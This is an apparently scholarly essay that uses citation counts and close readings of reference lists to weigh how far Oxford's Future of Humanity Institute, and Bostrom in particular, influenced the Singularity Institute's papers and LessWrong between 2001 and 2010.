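# Citation evidence for Oxford's influence on the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 2006–2014

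## The two institutes, their shared websites and the dispute over credit

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were small organisations that wrote about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence when few academics did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. The two had argued by email since the late 1990s. From 2006 both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Its offshoot, the forum LessWrong, opened in 2009 under FHI's name, with Yudkowsky as its main author.

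People who recount the field's history disagree about how much each side contributed. One way to check is to count how often the Singularity Institute's papers and plans, and the posts on LessWrong, cite Oxford work. This would show what the writers knew of that work and when, but not who first had an idea. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was twenty when he set up the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to build such a machine, and safety work was part of that project. Yudkowsky's April 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, lists three subjects of study: "seed AI", an AI able to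 understand and rewrite itself; "Friendly AI", a design for goals that would keep a powerful AI benevolent; and the Singularity, the point when smarter-than-human intelligence begins to drive events.

Yudkowsky produced most of the institute's early work. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design document. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, published in 2004, proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The institute also started a programming language, Flare, and dropped it in 2003. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and from 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference.

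Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Most of the documents relevant to a citation count carry the old name, so it is the natural one to use for the whole period.

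A month later MIRI launched a new website and explained that the design reflected a move from "movement-building" to technical research. Movement-building produces few reference lists, so citation counts capture little of it. *The Singularity Wars*, a history that Joshua Fox posted in February 2013, describes the institute, and Yudkowsky in particular, as having put much of their energy since 2008 into LessWrong and the study of rationality. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was then turning his online essays into two books on rationality. A count of formal papers would therefore miss much of what the institute's best-known author was writing in those years.

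### FHI and its late turn to AI

The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* puts FHI's founding in June 2005. FHI's first report of achievements starts in November 2005, so November is the better date for anything that depends on what the institute had produced. FHI's funding came from James Martin, a technology writer and philanthropist, who gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 through the Oxford school now named after him.

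*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account of what FHI did with it. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, worked at FHI from January 2006 until the end, so he knows its history from the inside but also has a stake in how it is portrayed. He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He recalls that in the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The chronology lists four arriving in 2006 alone (Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel), so the number probably varied a little, but FHI was tiny by either count.

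Its first large project had little to do with AI. ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, examined the ethics of human enhancement, and the Oxford team handled the part on improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. Over time the team settled on three interests: enhancement and other technologies that might change the human condition; global catastrophic and existential risks, meaning disasters that could wreck civilisation or permanently end humanity's prospects; and methods for thinking about such uncertain matters. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg admits that the team did some of this work to satisfy grants, on topics the researchers thought less important.

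He is not quite consistent about AI. He calls it a major focus "since the earliest days", but elsewhere writes that FHI's members had discussed the risk for years but that it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research". The second statement fits the record of projects and hiring much better. The shift towards AI began in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and found the chapter on AI outgrowing the rest. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011, and an early manuscript of the book circulated among the participants. Stuart Armstrong arrived in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to do technical work on AI safety. Bostrom's chapter was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which became a bestseller and made the subject widely known.

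A writer at the Singularity Institute who wanted to cite FHI on AI in 2007 would have found very little. A low citation count for those years may reflect how little FHI had published on AI more than anyone's opinion of Oxford. Two publications from 2008 were partial exceptions. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain and running it as software, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, though Yudkowsky wrote its chapter on AI.

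### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006 as a group blog about how people deceive themselves and how they might stop. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, ran it. He was also a research associate at FHI, as George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* confirms. The introductory post said that FHI had "brought" readers the forum, but that neither FHI nor Oxford University endorsed the opinions in it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* dates Bostrom's first post to 21 November and Yudkowsky's to 22 November. A few dozen people wrote for the blog over the next two years, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

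Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, and seeded it with his old posts. Any reader who received enough votes from other readers could publish there. He settled the plans with Hanson and Bostrom. The *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces his launch notice, which mentions further discussion "among Robin, Nick, and myself". The first "About" page, from 23 February 2009, credited only FHI, and LessWrong still displays that wording. A later version, still on the Alignment Forum, associates the site with both FHI and the Singularity Institute.

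These credit lines are weaker evidence of Oxford influence than they look. On the later *About* page of Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains that none of the organisations listed there as supporters had paid anyone to blog, and the FHI chronology describes the institute's direct contributions to LessWrong as minimal. FHI lent both sites its name, and a few of its people wrote for Overcoming Bias. Determining how much Oxford work the posts used requires examining the posts themselves.

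### Two claims about who made the field

The first claim is that one founder, Yudkowsky, created the field of AI risk. He was writing about the design of superhuman AI by 1998, founded an organisation to work on the problem in 2000, and then attracted many readers with his essays. The dates support this claim. FHI did not exist for the Singularity Institute's first five years, and it spent most of the next five on other things. Oxford's own editors went to Yudkowsky for the AI chapter in their book on catastrophes. Cato Unbound's short biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists that chapter and a second one on cognitive biases.

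The rival claim is that several groups, including Oxford, made the field. Bostrom was publishing on machine superintelligence as early as Yudkowsky was. He also introduced the notion of existential risk, which framed much of the later argument about AI, and his institute gave the subject conferences and a base at a university. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a scholarly history of existential risk studies, Beard and Torres divide the field into three waves and trace the first to a transhumanist worldview, which many people shared. (Transhumanists hope to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits.) Fox, in a 2013 history mainly about the Singularity Institute, rated FHI's work as a rival to that institute's and in some ways better. Sandberg makes a more modest claim for FHI, writing that for many topics it was "not the only early actor" and that outside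 associates often did most of the field-building.

Loose retellings tend to credit a single founder. In the Singularity Institute chronology, Yudkowsky founded Overcoming Bias, but *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a blogger's notice from three days after the launch, names five people, with Hanson first and Yudkowsky last. This one error is weak evidence about the larger question.

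The two claims are partly compatible. Yudkowsky may well have been the first to make safe AI the whole purpose of an organisation, while Oxford supplied concepts and arguments that the organisation later relied on. The disagreement is over whether the Singularity Institute and LessWrong drew on Oxford's work or developed alongside it. References are direct evidence on that question. They are less useful for deciding who deserves to be called a founder, which depends on how much weight one gives to posing a problem, naming it, or persuading universities to take it seriously.

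### Why 2006 to 2014, and what came before

A citation count should cover years when both institutes were publishing and each could still cite the other as an outsider. The first full year that qualifies is 2006, when Sandberg arrived and the blog began. The count stops at 2014 because *Superintelligence* came out that year. After that, anyone writing about AI risk was likely to cite the book, whatever they had read before, and FHI's funding rose substantially because of it. The institutes were also working together more closely. FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop led by the Singularity Institute, by then renamed, in November 2013 and another joint workshop in July 2014, and Armstrong co-wrote the institute's 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, on AI systems that accept correction. When people from both institutes write a paper together, its citations of either institute's work are poor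 evidence of influence.

One drawback of the starting date is that the two sides already knew each other's ideas well by then. They met on the Extropians list, an email forum for transhumanists. In August 1998 Bostrom gave the list his definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whatever it runs on (*FAQ*, Bostrom 1998). The next month Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the Singularity there at length with the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea. Hanson later put a selection of the posts on his website (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998).

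That December Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about whether a superintelligence would be good. Yudkowsky held that if there is an objectively right thing to do, superintelligent beings could be relied on to work it out and do it. Bostrom was not convinced. He pointed out, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his answer, that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence above which this would become impossible. Yudkowsky agreed that if such beings were not bound by morality "we have a REAL problem", but he thought it a mistake to build in a particular set of values. The next day Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms, but that its designers would still have to give it the values.

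They returned to the subject in February 1999. Yudkowsky (1999) praised Bostrom for imagining AIs that did not think like people, then argued that an AI could run without any initial goals. Bostrom (1999) answered that intelligent behaviour simply means smart, purposeful action. A month later, another member of the list said they could not imagine a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms, and Bostrom asked why it wouldn't.

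According to the chronology of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky came to accept between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Bostrom had been pressing that point on him since 1998. The order of events suggests that Bostrom influenced him, but Yudkowsky could have reached the conclusion independently. Mailing-list arguments don't appear in reference lists, and a citation count that begins in 2006 will miss any earlier influence between them.

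Citation evidence will, however, include the papers Bostrom wrote before FHI was founded in 2005, since people went on citing them. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* came out in 1998. He posted a draft of *Existential Risks* to the Extropians in May 2001 and published it in 2002. *Astronomical Waste*, on why preventing extinction should matter more than hastening progress, followed in 2003. Bostrom was a doctoral student in London until 2000 and a lecturer at Yale until 2002, and became a research fellow at Oxford only in 2003. The journal version of *Existential Risks* accordingly gives his address as Yale, but the copy on his own website (Bostrom 2002) has "Oxford University" under his name. FHI later featured *Astronomical Waste* among its own publications.

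## Deciding what counts as a reference to Oxford work

In 2010 the Singularity Institute published *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of its case for worrying about AI. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argued that a machine able to improve its own design might soon far surpass human intelligence, and could then wipe out humanity without malice, because it had other uses for the resources people need to live. Of the summary's 26 references, eight, five, two or one are references to Oxford work, depending on the rule.

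The *affiliate count* includes any work by someone who held an FHI post, paid or unpaid, when the citing document came out. The *staff count* is limited to FHI's salaried researchers but includes everything they wrote, even before FHI existed. The *institute count* includes only work written or edited at FHI, so it leaves out anything from before November 2005. The *used-work count* is the institute count minus any book listed only because it contains a chapter by someone else.

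The staff count covers five works in the summary's list. Bostrom wrote three of them alone: *Existential Risks* (2002), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) and *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He also edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) with Ćirković and wrote the brain emulation roadmap (2008) with Sandberg. The affiliate count adds two works by Robin Hanson and one by Jason Matheny, who later directed IARPA, the US intelligence research agency.

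| Rule | What it counts in the 2010 summary | Number | Share of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | The five staff works, two by Hanson, one by Matheny | 8 | 31% |
| Staff | Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2004, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the roadmap | 5 | 19% |
| Institute | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the roadmap | 2 | 8% |
| Used-work | The roadmap | 1 | 4% |

Matheny is the one uncertain case. According to a news item from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he was a research associate there from 2009 to 2010. FHI lists him among its former members under "Alumni research associates", separately from the research fellows. The summary came out in 2010, so he probably still held the post, but FHI gives only the years. If he had already left, the affiliate count is seven.

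The affiliate count overstates Oxford's influence because it includes work that Hanson and Matheny wrote when neither held an FHI post. George Mason University paid Hanson's salary. His two entries are an unpublished 1996 manuscript on betting markets as a way to pool opinions, and a paper on economic growth under machine intelligence that he had drafted by 1998. FHI did not exist in either year. Matheny published his article on the cost-effectiveness of preventing human extinction in 2007, two years before his associateship began. The rule is still useful because associates did a good deal for the field, and a count of paid staff alone would leave them out. But it measures how much the two institutes moved in the same circles rather than how much one took from the other.

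For edited books, it seems better to count the book itself but leave out chapters by outsiders. The summary also cites two chapters by Yudkowsky, which he had drafted by 2006 and which appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. These could be counted as works "edited at FHI", but that would double the institute count to four and treat Yudkowsky's citations of himself as evidence of Oxford's influence on him.

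Even the book is a doubtful case. Yudkowsky and colleagues never cite it as a whole in the text. It has its own entry only because the citation style gives one to a book when the list includes several of its chapters. The used-work count is meant to exclude such entries, and here it leaves only the roadmap, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists as technical report 2008-3.

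The best rule depends on the claim being tested. For the claim that Bostrom's thinking shaped the Singularity Institute's, the staff count is the fairest of the four, since his arguments were the same whoever employed him. For the claim that FHI shaped it, as an organisation with a budget and a research programme, only the institute and used-work counts are relevant. The 2010 summary cites Bostrom quite often, but FHI hardly appears in it.

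### Bostrom's employers and the addresses on his papers

The summary ends with six recommended readings, three of them by Bostrom. Yudkowsky and colleagues send readers to his 2002 paper for an overview of possible causes of human extinction, his 2003 paper for the ethics of creating a superintelligent AI, and his 2004 chapter for how evolution might favour software whose only goal is to copy itself. The other three readings are by Yudkowsky, Matheny and Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. Bostrom was FHI's director, but all three of his pieces predate the institute, so the institute count for the list is zero.

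Whether they count as Oxford work in a looser sense depends on where he wrote them. He moved from Yale to Oxford in 2003, so the 2002 paper is Yale work and the 2004 chapter is Oxford work, though not FHI work. The 2003 paper could be either, since he may have written it before he moved. Counting everything written at Oxford, in any department, gives three or four references: the 2004 chapter, the two works from 2008 and perhaps the 2003 paper. When people say "Oxford" in arguments about credit, they often mean FHI, and counting only FHI work in this document lowers the total by one or two.

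The affiliations printed on a paper are a poor guide to whether it counts as institute work. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores how unchecked evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation and still turn out badly. The copy on Bostrom's website lists the Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Martin School under his name, but the chapter came out the year before either was founded. Relying on those affiliations would wrongly raise the institute count from two to three.

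Reprints cause a similar problem. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* shows that he republished *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in a philosophy journal in 2006, when he was running FHI. If Yudkowsky and colleagues had cited that version, anyone counting by date would have treated it as FHI work, although it was three years old. Such reprints were not rare. According to Sandberg, FHI's report on its first twenty months included 20 reprints and translations. References should therefore be classified by the date the work was first published.

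Dating works by first publication is still crude near the cutoff. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, came out in December 2005 and passes the test by a few weeks, but they presumably did some of the work earlier. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* notes that FHI featured the paper among its publications. A case like this can change a small count by one, so anyone who relies on the institute count should name the borderline works.

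### Lists, mentions and versions

A reference list gives each work one entry, however much the authors use it. Counting mentions, the places where the text names a person or work, shows more of the difference in use. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite works 35 times in the summary, counting repeats and including the abstract and the recommended readings. Eleven of the 35 citations (31%) are to work by FHI affiliates, six (17%) to work by FHI staff and one (3%) to work done at FHI. The first two shares are close to those from the reference list.

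Bostrom's 2004 chapter is mentioned three times in the summary, tied with Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as the most cited work. The summary cites the roadmap once, mentions Bostrom's 2002 and 2003 papers only as recommended reading, and never mentions *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It never names FHI or Oxford outside the reference list. Blog posts usually have no reference list, so only their mentions and links can be counted.

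Raw numbers and shares can also rank papers differently. Five references to Oxford work are a substantial share of a list of 26 but a minor share of a list of 200. Raw numbers therefore make long papers look more indebted to Oxford than shares do. In a list of 26, each reference is worth almost four percentage points, so a difference of one or two means little. Four of the 26 entries in the summary's list are self-citations, and excluding them raises the staff share from 19% to 23%. It is probably best to give the number of Oxford references, the length of the list and the number of self-citations.

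The choice of version matters more than any of this. The surviving PDF is a later version of the file the Singularity Institute issued in 2010. It has the MIRI name at the top, which the institute adopted in 2013, and its entry for one of Hanson's papers gives an access date of 20 May 2012. The summary also survives as a web page, MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which gives an access date of 7 or 8 January 2010 for every online source. That page is closer to the original, though somebody has edited it too, since it uses the new name except for one leftover "SIAI", the old initials.

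The web page has 23 references. The same four rules give counts of five, two, one and one, compared with eight, five, two and one for the PDF. The staff share is 9% for the web page and 19% for the PDF.

A change of citation style, not the addition of Oxford work after 2010, more than doubled the staff count in the PDF. The three extra entries are Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 and *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Both papers are also on the web page, among the recommended readings, with full publication details. The web page's numbered reference list includes only works cited in the body. The PDF cites author and year instead, so the recommended readings also needed entries in the list, as did the book containing Yudkowsky's chapters.

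The remedy is to count every work for which a document gives full publication details, whether in the reference list or under recommended reading, and to leave out books listed only because they contain a cited work. Each version then has 25 works, of which seven are by affiliates, four by staff and one from FHI. This seems a better basis for comparing documents than the reference list alone. But most published reference counts and most databases use the list as printed, so the report should give that number too.

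The PDF also updates some other entries. The web page cites the second edition of a standard AI textbook, from 2003, and the PDF cites the third, from 2010. Hanson's paper on growth is dated 1998 on the web page and "forthcoming" in the PDF. Neither change affects the Oxford counts, but they make the web page better evidence than the re-typeset PDF of what the institute had read by a certain year.

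### What a reference can prove

Even a perfect count of references would not fully measure influence, which is what matters here. Information scientists have studied the gap between the two since the 1970s, and Nicolaisen reviews their work in *Citation Analysis*. The review starts from the ideal that a perfectly scholarly paper would cite every earlier publication it drew on. In practice, authors omit some of these publications and cite others they did not need.

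In 1975, Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified all 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics, published in *Physical Review* between 1968 and 1972, by what each reference did in the text. They judged 41% to be perfunctory, meaning that the article did not really need them, and 14% to be negative, meaning that the author cited the work to disagree with it. In a follow-up, *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978) tested whether the classification was reproducible and reported that the tests strengthened it.

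Other researchers got lower figures. Nicolaisen describes Chubin and Moitra's 1975 study of 43 physics articles, which classed 20% of the references as unneeded and 5% as negative. In 1989, Cano asked engineers to classify the references in 42 of their own articles using Moravcsik and Murugesan's scheme, and they called 26% unneeded and 2% negative. The rate seems to depend on the field and on who classifies the references. These studies covered physicists and engineers, so their percentages may not hold for a small charity warning about an unfamiliar danger. Still, if between a fifth and two fifths of references in ordinary scientific papers are dispensable, a count of five may include one or two that are not evidence of influence.

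The 2010 summary has likely examples. Yudkowsky and colleagues propose that researchers build models of AI risk, and cite five works in a single bracket, including Bostrom's 2004 chapter and Hanson's paper on growth, without saying what any of them found. A reference list cannot distinguish this citation of Bostrom's chapter from their earlier, more substantial one, which supports the claim that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would put their resources into reproducing rather than supporting humans.

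Authors may also cite to persuade. In the mid-1980s, Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa to rate seven possible motives for each of about 900 references in their recent articles. Persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least important, and about 70% of the references had more than one motive. Some sociologists argued that scientists cite famous names mainly to borrow their authority. If so, the Singularity Institute's writers, who had few academic credentials, may have cited Oxford to gain respectability.

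The evidence for that stronger view is weak. Nicolaisen reports Howard White's point that Brooks's researchers almost certainly took "persuasion" to mean building a case, which is a good reason to cite something. White also found that authors cite people at every level of reputation, and if anything slightly favour the less eminent. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield looked at four scientific fields in 2003 and found that authors with short reference lists cited proportionally fewer of the authoritative papers. If prestige were the main motive, one would expect authors to keep those papers when they could include only a few references. None of this rules out name-dropping in a particular case. The Singularity Institute had more reason than most to want a university's name in its papers, but the summary doesn't draw attention to Oxford, and two of the three Bostrom papers it recommends appeared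 in obscure collections.

A reference also doesn't prove that the author read the work. Authors copy references from one another, and repeated errors can reveal the copying. In one study, 148 papers cited both a textbook and a certain article, and 23% of them repeated the textbook's error in the article's title. Copying is probably less of a concern for a group whose members had been arguing with Bostrom for years.

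Missing references are the more serious problem. In 1986, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, two American biologists, randomly chose 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew well. They read each paper for signs of earlier work and listed the references it should have had. The 15 papers needed at least 719 references to cover the influences the couple could see, but had only 216, or 30%. The best paper covered 64% of its influences, and the worst had no references. Ten years later, the couple wrote that 30% was typical of every field they knew, including botany, zoology and psychology.

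An obvious weakness of their method is that the same two people decided both what counted as an influence and whether the author had acknowledged it. A stricter reader might have found fewer influences. But even if the MacRobertses overestimated the number by half, authors were leaving out more than half of what they used. At the MacRobertses' own rate, the summary's 26 references would correspond to about 87 influences, about 60 of them uncited. This is only an illustration, not an estimate, because a summary of a few pages doesn't try to cite everything.

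The summary suggests that an AI might do what people would have told it to do if they had known more, thought faster and been better able to reflect on themselves. This is very close to the proposal in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* of 2004, but the only reference is to *A Theory of Justice* by the philosopher John Rawls. Yudkowsky and his colleagues left out their lead author's own work on one of their central ideas, though they can hardly have been unaware of it or hostile to it. The absence of a reference to Bostrom elsewhere is therefore poor evidence that he had no influence.

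Henry Small, an American information scientist, argued in 1978 that when many authors cite the same work for the same idea, the work becomes a symbol for that idea. The reference to Rawls is also an example of this. His several-hundred-page book here stands for "reflective equilibrium", the process of adjusting one's principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Authors can cite a work in this way without having learned the idea from it. Bostrom's 2002 paper can likewise stand for "existential risk". A reference to it may mean that his argument changed the author's mind, or only that the author needed a source for the term.

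The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so well known that people use it without citing its source, and eventually without knowing the source. The summary uses the word "superintelligence" without a citation, although Bostrom had published a definition in 1998. Perhaps the authors thought of it as ordinary vocabulary by then, or had never thought of it as his. Merton's effect complicates any count over several years, because citations to an author can fall either because people have lost interest in the work or because they have absorbed it completely. It also makes counts understate the influence of early contributors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both early, so it isn't clear whose influence is understated more.

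Citation analysts know all this, and usually reply that the errors cancel out. Nicolaisen quotes Small as conceding in 1987 that nobody can rely on a single reference list as a complete record of influences, but maintaining that references work as an indicator "statistically, in the aggregate". Anton Nederhof and Anthony van Raan argued in the same year that valid patterns would emerge from a large enough sample even if the citations in every paper were largely arbitrary.

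That defence is reasonable for a database of a million papers by authors who have never met, but much weaker for the Singularity Institute, whose papers came from a handful of people who worked together and shared their reading. If one of them habitually left out Bostrom, or habitually cited him, the others may well have done the same, and adding up their papers would repeat the bias instead of averaging it out. For such a small group, we need to check how each reference is used in the text as well as count it.

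A reference shows that the writers knew of a work by a certain date. The web page shows that the Singularity Institute's writers knew of Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2004, and of the roadmap, by about January 2010. To show influence, we have to find something in the text that came from the work. Of the five staff works, the 2004 chapter and the roadmap have a fair claim to influence by that test. The chapter supports a step in the argument that AI could be dangerous, and the roadmap supports one of the four research programmes the summary proposes. But the summary cites Omohundro for its main argument, that an AI would compete with people for resources, and the idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965.

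## Counting references in the Singularity Institute's papers

In August 2006, when FHI had been open for less than a year, Yudkowsky drafted two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Ćirković were editing. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* reviews experiments on why people misjudge disasters. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* argues that machines much smarter than people could either destroy humanity or protect it from other dangers. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) provides a baseline from four years before FHI opened.

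The table shows the counts for these three documents under the four rules and repeats the figures for the 2010 summary. It covers only papers with a full reference list to recount, so it leaves out Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and the papers Carl Shulman wrote with colleagues in 2009 and 2010. It also leaves out everything from 2011 to 2014, the institute's most productive years, including the mathematical papers and the technical research agenda.

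| Year | Paper | References | Affiliate | Staff | Institute | Used-work | Oxford works and their use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, for the term, its definition and a ranking of dangers |
| 2006 | Chapter on biases | 67 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | *Existential Risks*, for "good-story bias" |
| 2006 | Chapter on AI | 36 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | *Existential Risks*, for a definition; Bostrom (1998) and Sandberg (1999), on computing power |
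| 2010 | Summary, PDF version | 26 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Three older papers by Bostrom, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the brain emulation roadmap, and three works by associates |

The staff share is 5% in 2001, 1.5% and 8% in the two chapters of 2006, and 19% in 2010. The institute count is zero until 2010, mostly because FHI had published so little. One relevant FHI paper existed by August 2006. In December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom had argued that humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence that catastrophes are rare, because nobody would be around to observe humanity's extinction. In the chapter on biases, Yudkowsky makes the related point that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened, but he doesn't cite Tegmark and Bostrom.

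The staff column includes Bostrom throughout, as FHI's founder, and Sandberg from 2006, when he was hired. It excludes K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised nanotechnology, because he joined FHI years after these papers came out. Yudkowsky lists two works by Drexler in 2001 and two in the AI chapter. Counting them would bring the staff share to 15% and 14% respectively, and the small rise between the two would disappear. A historian who counted everyone FHI ever employed would find more "Oxford" in the early papers than anyone could have seen when they appeared.

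### The 2001 baseline

*Creating Friendly AI* is 278 pages long and has 20 references, six of which are novels or short stories. The list is so short that a work's absence from it is almost no evidence against that work's influence.

The list is probably not the original one either. The surviving PDF is a reissue under the MIRI name. It gives November 2012 as the access date for one web source and dates Bostrom's article to 2002, the year after Yudkowsky released the document. Somebody evidently compiled or revised the references for the reissue, so the total of 20 is unreliable. The reference to Bostrom is more reliable, because the text discusses his paper at some length.

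At the start of the chapter on policy, Yudkowsky credits Bostrom with the term "existential risk" and quotes his definition of it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom had sorted such risks into types and called sudden extinction a "Bang". Yudkowsky puts most forms of unfriendly AI in that class and notes that Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most probable of eleven Bangs.

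He then builds his own argument on the concept. People who are not used to thinking about existential risks may find them all equally unacceptable, and so choose badly between them. In his example, one plan has a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of running a 90% risk of catastrophe. The other is certain to run a 20% risk. Someone who cannot accept any risk may prefer the first plan because it might avoid all risk, but its probability of catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, compared with 20% for the second. He uses similar reasoning a few pages later to argue against "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies.

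If influence means that something in the text came from the cited work, this passage is stronger evidence of it than anything in the two chapters of 2006. Yudkowsky took a term, a definition and a classification from Bostrom, acknowledged all of them and used them. But Bostrom was at Yale at the time, so under the stricter rules one of the best-documented debts in the table doesn't count as a debt to Oxford.

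The dates also limit how much of the document could depend on Bostrom's paper. According to Yudkowsky's version history, he began circulating version 0.9 on 18 April 2001 and launched version 1.0 on 15 June. Bostrom posted his draft to the Extropians list in May. About four fifths of the final text by file size (748 of 909 kilobytes) existed in April. Unless Bostrom had shown him the paper privately, the design for a friendly AI can hardly have drawn on it, and the passage about existential risk was a late addition.

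Elsewhere in the document, Yudkowsky describes the stakes simply as the future of humanity, without Bostrom's vocabulary. His list of web pages specifically about friendly AI has two entries, by J. Storrs Hall and Peter Voss, and nothing by Bostrom. Bostrom seems to have given him a name for the danger and a way to compare it with others, but not to have been the source of his worry about it.

### The AI chapter of 2006

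The count for the AI chapter comes from a Korean translation of the August 2006 draft on the institute's website, which keeps the reference list in English. Three of the list's 36 entries are by people then working at FHI. No author has more than two works in the list. Bostrom has two, as do Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Ralph Merkle and Bill Hibbard, counting co-written works.

Many of the other entries are about evolution, psychology or mathematics. About a dozen deal with advanced machine intelligence or with technologies such as nanotechnology, and three of those are by Bostrom or Sandberg. So the Oxford share is 8% of the whole list but roughly a quarter of the specialist literature. The 8% figure is the conventional measure, but the share of specialist literature is probably closer to what people mean when they ask whether Oxford mattered to the field, though it requires a judgement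 about which works belong to it.

Yudkowsky uses *Existential Risks* to define an existential catastrophe, just before he divides failed attempts at friendly AI into technical and philosophical failures. A technical failure is an AI that does not work as its programmers expected. A philosophical failure is an AI that works as intended but was the wrong thing to build, such as one whose programmers tell it to impose communism because they sincerely believe communism will make people happy. Bostrom's definition suits this discussion well because it includes lost potential. A philosophical failure need not kill anyone, so a definition that covered only extinction would miss many such cases.

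However, Yudkowsky's 2006 paraphrase of Bostrom's definition is looser than the original. In 2001 he had quoted Bostrom's requirement that the loss of potential be permanent and drastic, but under the paraphrase it is enough for part of that potential to be destroyed. He may have been writing from memory. The two references count equally, although the first comes with an exact quotation and several paragraphs of discussion and the second with a one-sentence paraphrase.

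He cites the other two works, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and a paper by Sandberg on the physics of giant computers, in one bracket with Moravec and with Merkle and Drexler. The bracket supports one step in his argument about whether people will enhance human brains before they build AI. Copying a brain into a computer neuron by neuron would most likely require molecular nanotechnology, which could probably also produce a desktop computer with more processing power than the whole human population. Anyone able to copy a brain would therefore already have ample computing power for AI, and very likely the necessary brain science too, so AI should come first. The step matters to his conclusion, but he attributes no particular finding to any of the four works and could have dropped one or two without weakening the argument.

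The number of references is a poor measure of attention. Hibbard has two entries, the same as Bostrom, but Yudkowsky devotes far more of the chapter's text to Hibbard, in order to disagree with him. Yudkowsky quotes a long passage from Hibbard on training machines to love people by rewarding the machines when people look happy. He then spends much of a section explaining why this would fail, since a machine with that goal might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

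Yudkowsky writes in the introduction that he cites no major works on his subject because, as of January 2006, he could find none. This statement matters more to the dispute over credit than any of these entries. He later says his search turned up mostly short, non-technical papers with no reference in common except Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. But Bostrom had published *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2003. The list omits it, although Yudkowsky and five colleagues recommended it to readers four years later.

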